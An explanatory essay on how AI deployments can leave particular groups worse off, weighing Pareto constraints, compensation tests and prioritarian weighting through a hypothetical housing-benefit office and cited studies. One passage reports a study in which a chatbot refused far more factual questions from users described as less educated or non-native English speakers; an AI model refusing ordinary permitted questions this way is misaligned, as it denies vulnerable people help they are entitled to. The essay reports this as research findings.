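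The argument depends on different people losing each time. Suppose ten offices, each in charge of a different benefit, adopt systems with the same effects as in the housing-support case. If people fall into A, B or C at random each time, 5% face a higher risk of wrongful refusal after the first deployment, but after all ten, fewer than one person in 10,000 would expect more wrongful refusals in total than under the old arrangements. If the same people are in C every time, the average improvement is the same, but each member of C can expect 0.6 more wrongful refusals across the ten benefits, while each member of A can expect 0.5 fewer.

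There is some evidence that AI systems tend to fail the same people. *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. Every available system failed on some of the same inputs, and this happened more often than it would have if their mistakes were unrelated. When individual systems improved, the number of these shared failures rarely fell. The study covers systems from several years ago and doesn't track people through real benefit decisions. Still, an office that expects losses to even out ought to check whether the people its system fails have already lost out elsewhere.

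### An average that hid a loss

A randomised experiment in Kenya shows how an average can hide a group that AI leaves worse off. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The businesses included poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

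After three surveys of revenue and profit, the researchers gave 322 of the owners, chosen at random, an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March and now several generations old. The adviser answered each question with three to five practical suggestions and offered more detail on request. The other 318 owners received a standard business guide. Four more surveys followed over about two months, and 97% of participants completed them all.

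The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. They estimated that access to the adviser raised the index by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The experiment detected no average effect, but it could have missed a small gain or loss.

In a preregistered analysis, the researchers split the participants at the median of their earlier performance. The overall figure of 0.05 standard deviations turned out to be the midpoint between a loss for the weaker half and a gain for the stronger half. The adviser lowered the weaker half's performance by 0.09 standard deviations, equivalent to a drop of nearly 10% in profit or revenue, and raised the stronger half's by an estimated 0.19, or about 15%.

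These are subgroup results, which often fail to hold up because researchers can try many splits and report the interesting one. Otis and colleagues had planned three splits: earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. In their online appendix, they correct for having run several tests. The loss among the weaker businesses remains statistically significant (p = 0.02), as does the difference between the halves (p = 0.02). The gain among the stronger ones is less certain (p = 0.09), and its confidence interval includes zero. The published abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in the journal *Management Science*, reflects this uncertainty. It states that the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, but that the stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%". This is still only one experiment,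 using self-reported figures from young and fairly educated owners over two months.

Without a control group, anyone comparing profits before and during the experiment would have credited the AI with growth that mostly happened without it, and might have missed the damage to the weaker businesses. Average monthly profit rose from about 20,100 shillings to 25,700 in the control group, whose owners had the business guide, and from about 19,000 to 26,000 among owners with the AI adviser.

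A total in money would have made the damage even harder to see. Suppose a strong business earns 40,000 shillings a month and a weak one earns 8,000. If the first gains 15% and the second loses 10%, the gain is 6,000 shillings and the loss is 800. A development agency that added these up would see a clear success, because a percentage gain is worth more money at a larger business.

The researchers changed their minds about why the weaker businesses lost. In the draft of February 2024, they thought these owners had asked for help with harder problems. One owner wrote that low demand was bankrupting a shop, whereas owners of stronger businesses tended to ask how to expand. Good advice might not rescue a failing shop, and following it could cost money. But the evidence was weak, because a comparison of owners found no statistically significant difference, at the usual level, in how troubled their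 questions were (p = 0.10).

A later working paper by Otis and colleagues and the published article drop this explanation. They attribute the gap to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out, not to differences in the questions or the answers. According to Columbia Business School's account of the study, weaker owners more often followed generic advice, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. Stronger owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their business. The appendix gives the examples of price discounts, which might lower profits, and renting out new gaming accessories, which might raise them.

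The second explanation is more plausible because it accounts for different results from similar advice, but the experiment did not randomise which suggestions people followed. If hard questions caused the problem, an organisation trying to fix it might make the adviser refer owners of failing businesses elsewhere. If owners chose poorly among the suggestions, it could make the adviser give fewer generic ones or add a human coach. David Holtz, one of the researchers, thinks coaches may help and that the adviser is "just a few tweaks away" from benefiting the overwhelming majority.

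### When the weakest gained most

Most experiments before the Kenya study had found the opposite pattern. Otis and colleagues list four, covering office writing, programming, consulting and customer support, in which low performers gained more from AI than high performers. Two of the four found average improvements of about half a standard deviation, an effect the Kenya results rule out for the Kenyan setting.

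*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with access resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The company introduced the assistant in stages, not by random assignment, and the assistant was built on an early GPT model. The finding about who gained most is a subgroup result, although the pattern recurs in several other studies.

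The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a specific question and can send it almost unchanged, so a beginner can answer more like the best agents do. A shopkeeper gets a list of ideas, some good and some bad for that shop, and needs judgment to choose among them. Otis and colleagues also distinguish well-defined tasks, where suggestions tend to be either all helpful or all harmful, from open-ended ones, where their quality varies.

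So an organisation cannot assume that AI will either hurt or help the weakest. It should be especially careful about taking reassurance from the customer-support study if its own system gives people advice they have to evaluate themselves. Even in customer support, a Pareto constraint on groups might have blocked the assistant if the company had counted the best agents as a group and the quality of their work as the outcome.

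### Good predictions, worse outcomes

Accuracy can mislead a decision-maker more than an average outcome can, because a harmful decision can make the prediction it was based on come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the radiotherapy example and also work out in general when this can happen.

These made-up numbers fit the paper's set-up. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survive for six months. The hospital then starts using a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and as a result treats only the first group. Survival in the second group falls to 30%, and overall survival falls from 60% to 50%.

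The model nevertheless looks better on a common measure, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. This measure rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that it never falls when a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, provided the treatment harms neither group. The result holds however well the model predicted in the old data. A hospital could test a model thoroughly on past records and still learn nothing about whether using it would harm patients.

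A model's measured performance can also fall because its deployment helps patients. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients, more of them survive. Their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, and the model's measured performance falls. A hospital that watched only this measure might withdraw a system that was saving lives. The paper also shows that, in its set-up, if a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment, using the model changed no outcomes.

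In this simple set-up, though, average survival cannot hide the harm. Only one group's treatment changes, so if that group does worse, the average falls too. The average could hide the harm if the hospital gave the freed places to other patients who benefited more, but that goes beyond what the paper proves.

### Updates and personal details

An office also has to repeat the comparison when it changes an approved system. Engineers call it a *regression* when a new version fails on a case that the old one handled correctly. A new version can make fewer errors overall and still have many regressions.

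Staff can make this worse without being careless. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows that a more accurate version of a system can lower the joint performance of people and AI. Users learn where the old version often fails and check those cases. If the new version makes its mistakes elsewhere, users keep checking the old cases and miss the new mistakes. In the housing office, caseworkers who had learned to review the system's decisions about self-employed applicants might miss new mistakes about people without a fixed address.

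A newer system can also introduce a kind of error that was rare before. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In about 1% of the recordings, the transcript contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Long pauses seemed to contribute. Google's speech-recognition services did not invent comparable text from the recordings that had repeatedly caused Whisper to do so. The tests date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But an office that compared transcription services by the average number of wrong words could easily have overlooked the problem.

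Personalisation can leave a group worse off even if the model stays the same. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three chatbot models on factual questions, sometimes preceded by a short invented biography of the user. Some models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little formal education or limited English. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus declined to answer almost 11% of questions from users described as both less educated and non-native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. The models are from 2024 and the users were fictional, so newer products may behave differently with real people. But the design is useful because it compares how each group was treated with how it would have been treated without personalisation.

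M-25-21 requires US agencies to reassess high-impact AI after significant modifications, but it doesn't require them to compare the new version with the old one group by group. The housing office could make that comparison before each release by running both versions on the same past applications, including many from group C and other small groups.

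## Requiring that no group loses, and compensating those that do

If an office compares a new system with the old method group by group and finds that any group does worse, a Pareto constraint forbids the deployment, however much the other groups gain. The constraint is appealing because nobody has to decide how much one group's loss matters compared with another's gain. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened adding up different people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. If a change raises some readings and lowers none, the office can approve it without combining them.

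### The constraint for persons and for groups

Write *u*(*i*, new) for how well person *i* fares under the deployment and *u*(*i*, base) for how well the same person fares under the baseline. A Pareto constraint on persons permits the deployment only if

*u*(*i*, new) ≥ *u*(*i*, base) for every person *i*.

A constraint on groups uses the average *U* over a group's members instead:

*U*(*g*, new) ≥ *U*(*g*, base) for every group *g*.

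As with finer and coarser groups, a deployment that passes the personal version also passes the group version, but not the other way round.

The personal version blocks almost any large deployment. If a switch gave each of 10,000 applicants an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing support, the chance that nobody lost it would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. Hicks saw the same difficulty in economic policy. Almost any reform changes prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts people on the other, so no simple reform could meet the requirement.

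Both versions also favour whichever method came first. If the housing office had used the AI system from the start, switching to caseworkers would add 445 wrongful refusals in A and B, so the constraint would forbid that switch too.

The group version is weaker but usable. The housing office needs only three comparisons, which it can make before release, and one unlucky individual doesn't stop the deployment. The rule still has to allow for chance. If a system changed nothing for 20 groups, and each group's estimate were equally likely to come out slightly better or slightly worse, the chance that none would come out worse is about one in a million. A workable rule therefore tolerates small apparent losses, up to a limit that someone has to set.

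### Consent, vetoes and paralysis

Some economists have defended a rule much like the personal version on grounds of consent. In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliament should vote on each new item of spending together with the tax to pay for it, and should need near-unanimous approval. Taxation is coercive, and a simple majority could make everyone else pay for things only the majority wants. Under Wicksell's rule, as Filoso (2026) explains in *The Impossible Unanimity*, a package passes only if it leaves no one worse off on balance.

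James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the idea in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They compare a majority that outvotes a minority to a factory whose smoke drifts over its neighbours, since both harm others without compensating them. Under unanimity, anyone who expects to lose can withhold agreement until the others offer enough in return. The unanimity test and the compensation test are then the same, provided "compensation" means whatever payment secures agreement.

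The usual objection to this rule is that it leads to paralysis, because one refusal can block what nearly everyone wants, and people who would lose little can demand a lot in return for agreeing. The housing-support deployment is worth 2.67 million euros a year to A and B, so a member of C who stood to lose 6,000 euros could demand 100,000 to agree. Filoso describes the veto as an invitation to blackmail, and Wicksell settled for large majorities, such as three quarters or seven eighths, instead of unanimity.

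Buchanan and Tullock accept that bargaining towards full agreement can take more time and effort than it is worth. They apply unanimity to the choice of voting rules instead. Everyone might agree in advance to let a majority decide certain matters, if each person expects the benefit of less bargaining to outweigh what they lose when outvoted. This assumes that people cannot predict which side they will be on and expect to change sides more or less at random. Members of C who expect every new system to fail them have no such reason to agree, just as they had no reason to trust that losses would even out over time.

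Rae (1975) rejects the ideal of consensus, arguing that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible and that vulnerability to other people's authority is inescapable. A veto does not protect people who would lose if a change were blocked. In the housing office example, if a member of C vetoes the system, A and B keep the 445 wrongful refusals it would have avoided, and the people refused never agreed to that.

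Wicksell held that consent was fair only if people started from a just distribution. But making the distribution just would impose losses on the rich, who could veto the change. According to Filoso, Wicksell never resolved this problem, and Buchanan kept the requirement of consent but dropped that of a just starting distribution.

The blackmail objection is much weaker when the office applies the group constraint by measuring outcomes. Nobody in C can hold out for 100,000 euros, because the office only has to bring C's refusal rate back to 20%. The objection that the rule protects the status quo applies just as much to this version.

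### Gains large enough to compensate

The Kaldor–Hicks test came out of a dispute about the Corn Laws, the British duties on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts how the economist Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counted equally in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no basis for assuming this. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they didn't need to. If the winners could fully compensate the landlords and still be better off, economists could call the repeal a gain in production and let politicians decide whether to pay the landlords.

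Later that year, Hicks built the same idea into the definition of an efficient economy. A "permitted reorganisation" had meant one that harmed nobody. He widened the term to include any reorganisation that would *allow* compensation and still show a net advantage.

The repeal of the Corn Laws may have been a poor example. Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, modelled the British economy of the 1840s and estimated that repeal left the country's overall welfare roughly unchanged. If so, the winners would have had little or nothing left after compensating the losers.

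In the housing-support case, the gains look large enough to compensate group C. Its net loss is 30 × 6,000 = 180,000 euros a year. A gains 2.4 million and B gains 270,000, which together is almost fifteen times C's loss. If 130 people in C newly lost support, the highest number consistent with the office's figures, compensating each of them in full would cost 780,000 euros, still much less than A and B gain.

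However, these sums leave out the taxpayers, who pay for every additional euro of support that applicants receive. If taxpayers count as losers, their loss cancels out the applicants' net gain of 2.49 million euros, and the result of the test depends on whether the system costs less to run. To exclude this loss, the office would have to argue that taxpayers cannot complain about paying what eligible people are owed. That may well be right, but it is a claim about entitlement, and the Kaldor–Hicks test was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

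Interfluidity's 2014 blog post *Welfare economics* states the best-known objection: "Nobody harmed by a change can eat a 'potential' Pareto improvement." *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise* (Cayford, 2023) uses an example to explain why the potential alone proves so little. Albert would rather have Janet's slice of pie than a dollar, and Janet would rather have the dollar. If Albert pays a dollar for the slice, both are better off. If he takes it without paying, the gain measured in money still exceeds the loss. But Albert may be well fed, while Janet has eaten nothing else all day and needs the dollar for the bus. Without the payment, nobody can tell whether the transfer did more good than harm unless they compare Albert's satisfaction with Janet's, which the test was meant to avoid.

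Cayford argues that Kaldor and Hicks understood this and that later economists dropped the requirement to pay compensation. Hicks's article only partly supports this claim. Hicks regretted that past reforms usually went through without compensation, so that progress "has accumulated a roll of victims". He also told economists not to endorse a reform until they had judged it together with some means of compensation, including its cost. But he saw no ground for saying that compensation should always be given, because people with opposed interests would never agree on a principle for it.

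The main defence of the permissive version is that economists should report whether there is more to share and elected politicians should decide who gets it. This is reasonable where the same government controls both the reform and the taxes. An office that runs one benefit usually cannot tax anyone or set up a new payment, so if it relies on the test, it depends on someone else to compensate the groups that lose.

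### Approving a change and then its reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the test: a move from one situation to another can pass it, and then the move back can pass it too. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a small example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in which one person owns only wheat and the other only cotton, and both would rather have one unit of each than two units of either.

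| | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 wheat, 0 cotton | 1 wheat, 0 cotton |
| Person 2 | 0 wheat, 1 cotton | 0 wheat, 2 cotton |

The project passes the test because Person 2 could afterwards give Person 1 one unit of cotton. Person 1 would then have one unit each of wheat and cotton, which is better than two units of wheat, and Person 2 would have one unit of cotton, the same as before.

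Now suppose the project has gone ahead, nobody has paid any compensation, and someone proposes to undo it. That proposal passes the test too, because once the original situation was restored, Person 1 could give Person 2 one unit of wheat. Person 2 would then have one unit of each good, which is better than two units of cotton, and Person 1 would have one unit of wheat, the same as after the project.

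Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal does not. Interfluidity points out that this still allows cycles among three options, in which A beats the status quo, B beats A, and the status quo beats B.

Just and colleagues think critics have made too much of the paradox. It disappears if the winners actually compensate the losers. If production possibilities are fixed, it also can't occur unless at least one person wants less of some good as they get richer, which is unusual. New technology can cause a reversal even with ordinary goods, but only if it yields more of one thing and less of another. They argue that new technology usually yields at least as much of everything, and that planners can often choose among many intermediate versions. Interfluidity thinks the problem is less rare, because it becomes more likely as the numbers of people and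 goods grow.

The housing-support case cannot produce a reversal as long as the office counts only euros, because the larger sum is larger whichever direction the comparison runs. A deployment that brought quicker decisions but less time with a caseworker would be more vulnerable to a reversal, because it increases one good while reducing another, and an office offered two fixed packages can't choose a version in between.

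### Whether the compensation arrives

Trade policy offers decades of experience with promised compensation. In 1962, as it prepared to cut tariffs, the United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance to give money and retraining to workers who lost their jobs to imports. The conditions were so strict that no group of workers qualified until 1969. Congress loosened them in 1974, but workers still had to apply, and officials had to find that trade had contributed to their job losses.

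When Chinese imports later put many American factories out of business, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid out little. In a 2013 study, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas that faced more and less of this competition. In the harder-hit areas, ordinary disability insurance payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Government transfers of all kinds replaced only a small part of the lost earnings. The programme's power to approve new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

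The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases went to more lenient and stricter investigators, and found that approval for help raised a worker's earnings by about 50,000 dollars in total over ten years. An earlier official evaluation, however, found that participants earned less than similar workers over its four-year follow-up. Even if Hyman's estimate is right, the programme failed most of the people who lost out, because it did not reach them.

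The housing office would find it even harder to identify the people it made worse off. A laid-off worker knows that the factory closed, but a person whom the AI system wrongly refuses may not know that the refusal was wrong, let alone that a caseworker would have approved the claim. To compensate the people it wrongly refused, the office would have to know which refusals were wrong, and if it knew that, it could approve those claims instead.

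The office could instead pay the whole group. Dividing 180,000 euros among C's 500 eligible members would give each of them 360 euros and restore the group's average income, so the deployment would satisfy a group constraint on income. But an eligible person whom the system refused would have 360 euros instead of 6,000, and most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing. The actual cost would also be higher than 180,000 euros, because the office cannot tell which of the people it refuses are eligible, so it would have to pay them all.

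Appeals get compensation to the right people more reliably, if those people appeal. Someone who wins after a year can receive the full 6,000 euros in arrears. But if they lost their home in the meantime, the arrears won't bring it back or undo the disruption to a child who had to change schools because of the move. The money owed is therefore a minimum estimate of what full compensation would cost.

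### Sharing the gains from AI in advance

Some proposals apply the idea of compensation to AI as a whole. In a 2018 talk, the engineer Eric Drexler used the word "Paretotopian" for goals that would leave nearly everyone much better off. He reasoned that if AI greatly expands what the world can produce, rivals have less reason to risk fighting over shares. Suppose two countries each have resources of 1, and AI raises the total from 2 to 100. An equal split gives each country 50. Seizing everything would give the winner 100, only twice as much, and a country that tried and failed could lose its 50.

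This argument is about incentives and doesn't ensure that anyone shares. A world in which AI *could* make everyone richer passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if one company keeps all the gains. Countries that care about power over each other as well as wealth may still think the fight is worthwhile.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020 to make the sharing binding. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of the world's annual output, a threshold that is now over a trillion dollars. Companies might sign because each thinks it will probably never have to pay. Similarly, Buchanan and Tullock expect people to agree on voting rules because they don't yet know who will lose under them.

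The clause deals with concentrated wealth and would do little for people harmed by a particular deployment. It would pay out only if a developer made enormous profits, and the donations would go to broad public purposes. A system that wrongly refused 30 more people in C might never earn its developer anything close to a windfall.

### Pareto methods in machine learning

Engineers can sometimes avoid the need for compensation by building a model that harms no group. Several methods for this are labeled "Pareto" or "no harm", but they use different baselines.

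*Fairness With Minimal Harm* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2019) defines each group's *risk* as the average size of the model's errors for members of that group. A model is on the *Pareto front* if no other model of the same type could lower one group's risk without raising another's. The method looks for the optimal no-harm classifier, which is the model on the front with the smallest gap in risk between the best-served and worst-served groups. If one group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, some gap may remain, and forcing it to zero would mean making predictions for the other group worse than necessary.

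They tested the method on records of intensive-care patients, predicting who would die. They grouped the patients by age, ethnicity and whether they survived. An ordinary model was right about 97.9% of the older white patients who survived but only 23.4% of those who died. The method's model was right about 74.6% and 72.5% of these two groups, respectively. Across all patients, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 75.7%, and the method's model was less accurate than the ordinary one for all four groups of survivors. A hospital might accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed deaths. But "no harm" here means no *unnecessary* harm compared with the other available models, so a group can still end up worse off than before.

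In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) come closer to a Pareto constraint. They train a separate model for each group and compare it with a *pooled* model that ignores group membership. They require each group's model to be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model (*rationality*) and as any other group's model (*envy-freeness*). Both conditions apply to a group's average accuracy, so some members may still get a wrong answer where the pooled model would have been right.

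In one of their examples, separate models keep either group from losing accuracy for the other's benefit. Two groups of 604 and 600 people have opposite patterns in their data, and a separate model for each group makes errors on about a third of its members. A pooled model can follow only one pattern, so it follows the slightly larger group's and makes errors on about two thirds of the smaller group. Requiring the pooled model to be equally accurate for both groups would make the error rate 50% in each, up from about a third in the larger group and down from about two thirds in the smaller one.

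Small groups may not have enough data for this. Ustun and colleagues prove that both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples *n* from each group satisfies

*n* ≥ (64 ln|*H*| + 4 ln(2|*Z*|²/δ)) / ε².

Here |*H*| is the number of candidate models, |*Z*| is the number of groups, and ε is the smallest advantage in training error that a group's own model has over the alternatives. With 1,000 candidates, three groups, an advantage of six percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 129,000 examples per group, but C has only 500 eligible applicants. The formula is deliberately conservative, and fewer examples may be enough in practice, so the method also involves testing the models on held-out data and dropping splits that appear to leave a group worse off.

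Later tests confirm that splitting the data isn't a general solution. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) trained separate classifiers by gender and by age on a set of skin-lesion images. The separate classifiers did no better than the shared model, so the only way to avoid harm was to give every group the shared model again. For offices that have no data on group membership, *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) offers a method that forms its own groups and aims to give each one a model it would prefer. The guarantee covers the groups the method forms, so an office worried about C would still have to check C.

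### Efficient but worse than before

A model can leave a group worse off than before even if it is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could improve it for one group without making it worse for another. Hicks pointed out that whole economies likewise have indefinitely many efficient arrangements, and that society cannot move from its current position to some of them without making somebody worse off.

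Suppose the housing office's developer offers three more versions of the AI system, so that the office has only five methods to choose from. The table gives the wrongful refusals under each method.

| Method | A | B | C | Pareto-efficient? | No group worse off than with caseworkers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 800 | 180 | 100 | No | (baseline) |
| Proposed system | 400 | 135 | 130 | Yes | No |
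| Version 2 | 520 | 150 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Version 3 | 600 | 170 | 98 | No | Yes |
| Version 4 | 1,440 | 270 | 90 | Yes | No |

Version 3 improves on the caseworkers for every group, but it is inefficient because version 2 is better for all three. Version 4 is efficient only because no other method makes fewer errors in C. It wrongly refuses 18% of each group, so an office that picked the efficient method with the smallest gap between groups would choose it, although A and B would do far worse than they do now. A group-level Pareto constraint permits versions 2 and 3, and an office that also cared about efficiency would choose version 2.

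The word "frontier" can mislead even more when it doesn't refer to the groups' own outcomes. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study the trade-off between how well a system serves the organisation that uses it and a single fairness score. They prove that the best trade-offs, which form the frontier, always come from applying a separate cut-off to each group's predicted probabilities. An auditor needs only the distribution of those probabilities within each group to locate the frontier, and can then measure how far an existing system falls short of it. This could help in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether the organisation could have met its goals with less inequality.

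Their invented example of a medical treatment, however, shows how an efficient rule can harm people. The treatment helps patients who have a disease and, through side effects, harms those who don't by the same amount. The hospital loses only half as much from a needless treatment as it gains from a useful one. If it ignored fairness, it would treat anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of having the disease, though patients benefit on average only if their chance is above one in two.

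Wilms and Heitz then require the average benefit in two groups to be more equal. At one point on the frontier, the hospital raises the cut-off for the worse-off group to 0.42, which spares some of its members needless side effects. It also treats everyone in the better-off group, including people who are almost certainly healthy. To narrow the gap further, the hospital starts withholding treatment from the members of the better-off group who are *most* likely to be ill. This lowers that group's average benefit without helping anyone in the other group, which is levelling down. This rule is still on the frontier because no other rule serves the hospital as well at that level of equality.

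To turn any of these methods into a Pareto constraint, the office has to require that the new model do no worse for any group than the old method did. In Ustun and colleagues' rationality condition, the caseworkers would replace the pooled model as the baseline. The office would then need to know how often the caseworkers wrongly refused people in each group. Its ordinary records may not show this, because staff seldom recheck a refused application unless the applicant appeals. The office would have to review a sample of old refusals from groups A, B and C before it could say whether a new model made any of them worse off.

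## Giving extra weight to people who are badly off

A Pareto constraint on groups rejects the housing-support deployment because 30 more people in C would lose support, and would still reject it if A were a hundred times larger. A test of total benefit counts a refusal in C the same as a refusal in A, although a refused member of C lives on 4,000 euros a year and a refused member of A lives on 14,000. Prioritarianism gives C's losses more weight, but large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh them.

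Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) gave prioritarianism its best-known statement: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit starts from an example by Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the handicapped child would get special medical treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the handicapped child would from the city. A parent who went by total benefit would therefore choose the suburb. A prioritarian might choose the city, but would also choose the suburb if the healthy child's gain were large enough. Parfit thinks no principle settles how large that gain must be, so we have to use our judgement.

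Money usually does more good for poor people than for rich people, and even a utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of benefits, would take that into account. The extra weight comes on top of this difference. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, who has turned the view into a method for judging policies, therefore starts by measuring each person's well-being. The analyst then applies a formula that gives more weight to changes at low levels of well-being, and adds up the results.

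### Equality, maximin and sufficiency

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it bad that some people are worse off than *others*, while prioritarians care only about how well off each person is in absolute terms. Parfit compares the prioritarian view to the fact that people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. When the AI system halves A's refusal rate, an egalitarian regrets that the gap between A and C widens. A prioritarian welcomes A's gain and objects only to the rise in C's own rate from 20% to 26%.

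The *maximin* rule is to make the worst-off position as good as possible. It resembles John Rawls's principle, quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, that inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". If the housing office applies maximin to groups, it rejects the system, because C is the poorest group and its average income falls from 8,800 to 8,440 euros. Applying the rule to persons doesn't settle the choice, because the poorest person has 4,000 euros either way.

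Maximin can also impose large losses on everyone else. Of the five methods available to the office after the developer offered more versions, version 4 makes the fewest errors in C, so maximin applied to groups selects it. Compared with version 2, version 4 spares five people in C a wrongful refusal but adds 1,040 wrongful refusals in A and B.

*Sufficiency* is the view that what matters is whether people have enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, illustrate its appeal with a case in which ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only 40 units. If the food is split equally, everyone gets four units and dies, whereas giving five units each to eight people saves those eight.

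Choosing the threshold is difficult because it can change which option does better. If "enough" means 9,000 euros a year, the caseworkers leave 100 eligible applicants below it and the AI system leaves 130, so the system does worse. If it means 13,000 euros, all 500 members of C are below it whatever the office decides, along with anyone refused in B. The caseworkers then leave 680 people below the threshold and the system leaves 635, so the system does better. Human rights law has a related idea called the minimum core, which is an essential level of a right that a state must secure for everyone as a priority.

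Public services often prioritize by strict ranking, helping everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. This works more like maximin than like a weighting. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare strict ranking with giving each category a fixed share of scarce places, such as housing for homeless people. They show that under a strict ranking, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as places run short. Suppose there are 100 people in each of two categories. With 120 places, everyone in the first category gets one and so do 20% of the second, a ratio of five to one. With 101 places, the ratio is a hundred to one. If the service instead reserved 60% of places for the first category, the ratio would be 1.5 to one in both cases. Fixed shares are not quite prioritarian either, because they don't depend on how much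 good a place would do.

### The housing-support calculation

The economist Anthony Atkinson devised a common formula for giving more weight to people with less. If *w* is a person's yearly income, the office adds up

*w*^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

for everyone, or the natural logarithm of *w* if γ = 1, and deploys the system if the sum is higher than with the caseworkers. The number γ (gamma) sets how much extra weight the poor get. An additional euro for someone with half as much income counts 2^γ times as much: the same at γ = 0, twice as much at γ = 1, four times at γ = 2 and eight times at γ = 3.

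This calculation assumes that only the net changes occur, so 400 people in A and 45 in B gain support and 30 in C lose it. At γ = 1, a gain in A counts as ln(20,000) − ln(14,000) = 0.357, and a loss in C counts as ln(10,000) − ln(4,000) = 0.916, about 2.6 times as much. The table gives the results for four values of γ, with one person's gain in A as the unit.

| γ | Gains in A | Gains in B | Losses in C | Balance (rounded) | Deploy? |
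|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 45 | 30 | +415 | Yes |
| 1 | 400 | 51 | 77 | +374 | Yes |
| 2 | 400 | 58 | 210 | +248 | Yes |
| 3 | 400 | 67 | 605 | −139 | No |

At γ = 2, one loss in C counts as much as seven gains in A, and at γ = 3 it counts as much as 20. The decision switches from deploying to not deploying between γ = 2.7 and γ = 2.8. An office can therefore give much more weight to the poor than to the better off and still deploy a system that makes the poorest group worse off.

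The assumption about net changes does not matter. If the system refused 130 people in C whom the caseworkers would have approved, and approved 100 whom they would have refused, the sum would be the same, because it depends only on how many people end up at each income. Like a simple total, it is unaffected by which eligible people lose their support.

The list of options matters more. Using the system for A and B and keeping caseworkers for C is better than the original proposal at every value of γ, since it spares 30 people in C and changes nothing for anyone else. If the office can't do that but can adopt version 2, it should prefer version 2 to the original proposal once γ reaches about 1.5. It would prefer version 4 only if γ were above 5.

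### Choosing the weight

One way to find someone's γ is to ask how much they would give up for a more equal result. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe such a question for managers at LinkedIn, the professional network. A company expects a million visits a week, with 95% of them from the more active half of its users. It could change the split to 70/30, but total visits would fall. The manager is asked for the lowest total they would accept. By the paper's formula, a manager who would accept a minimum of about 750,000 visits has a γ of 0.5, and one who would accept a minimum of about 480,000 has a γ of 1.

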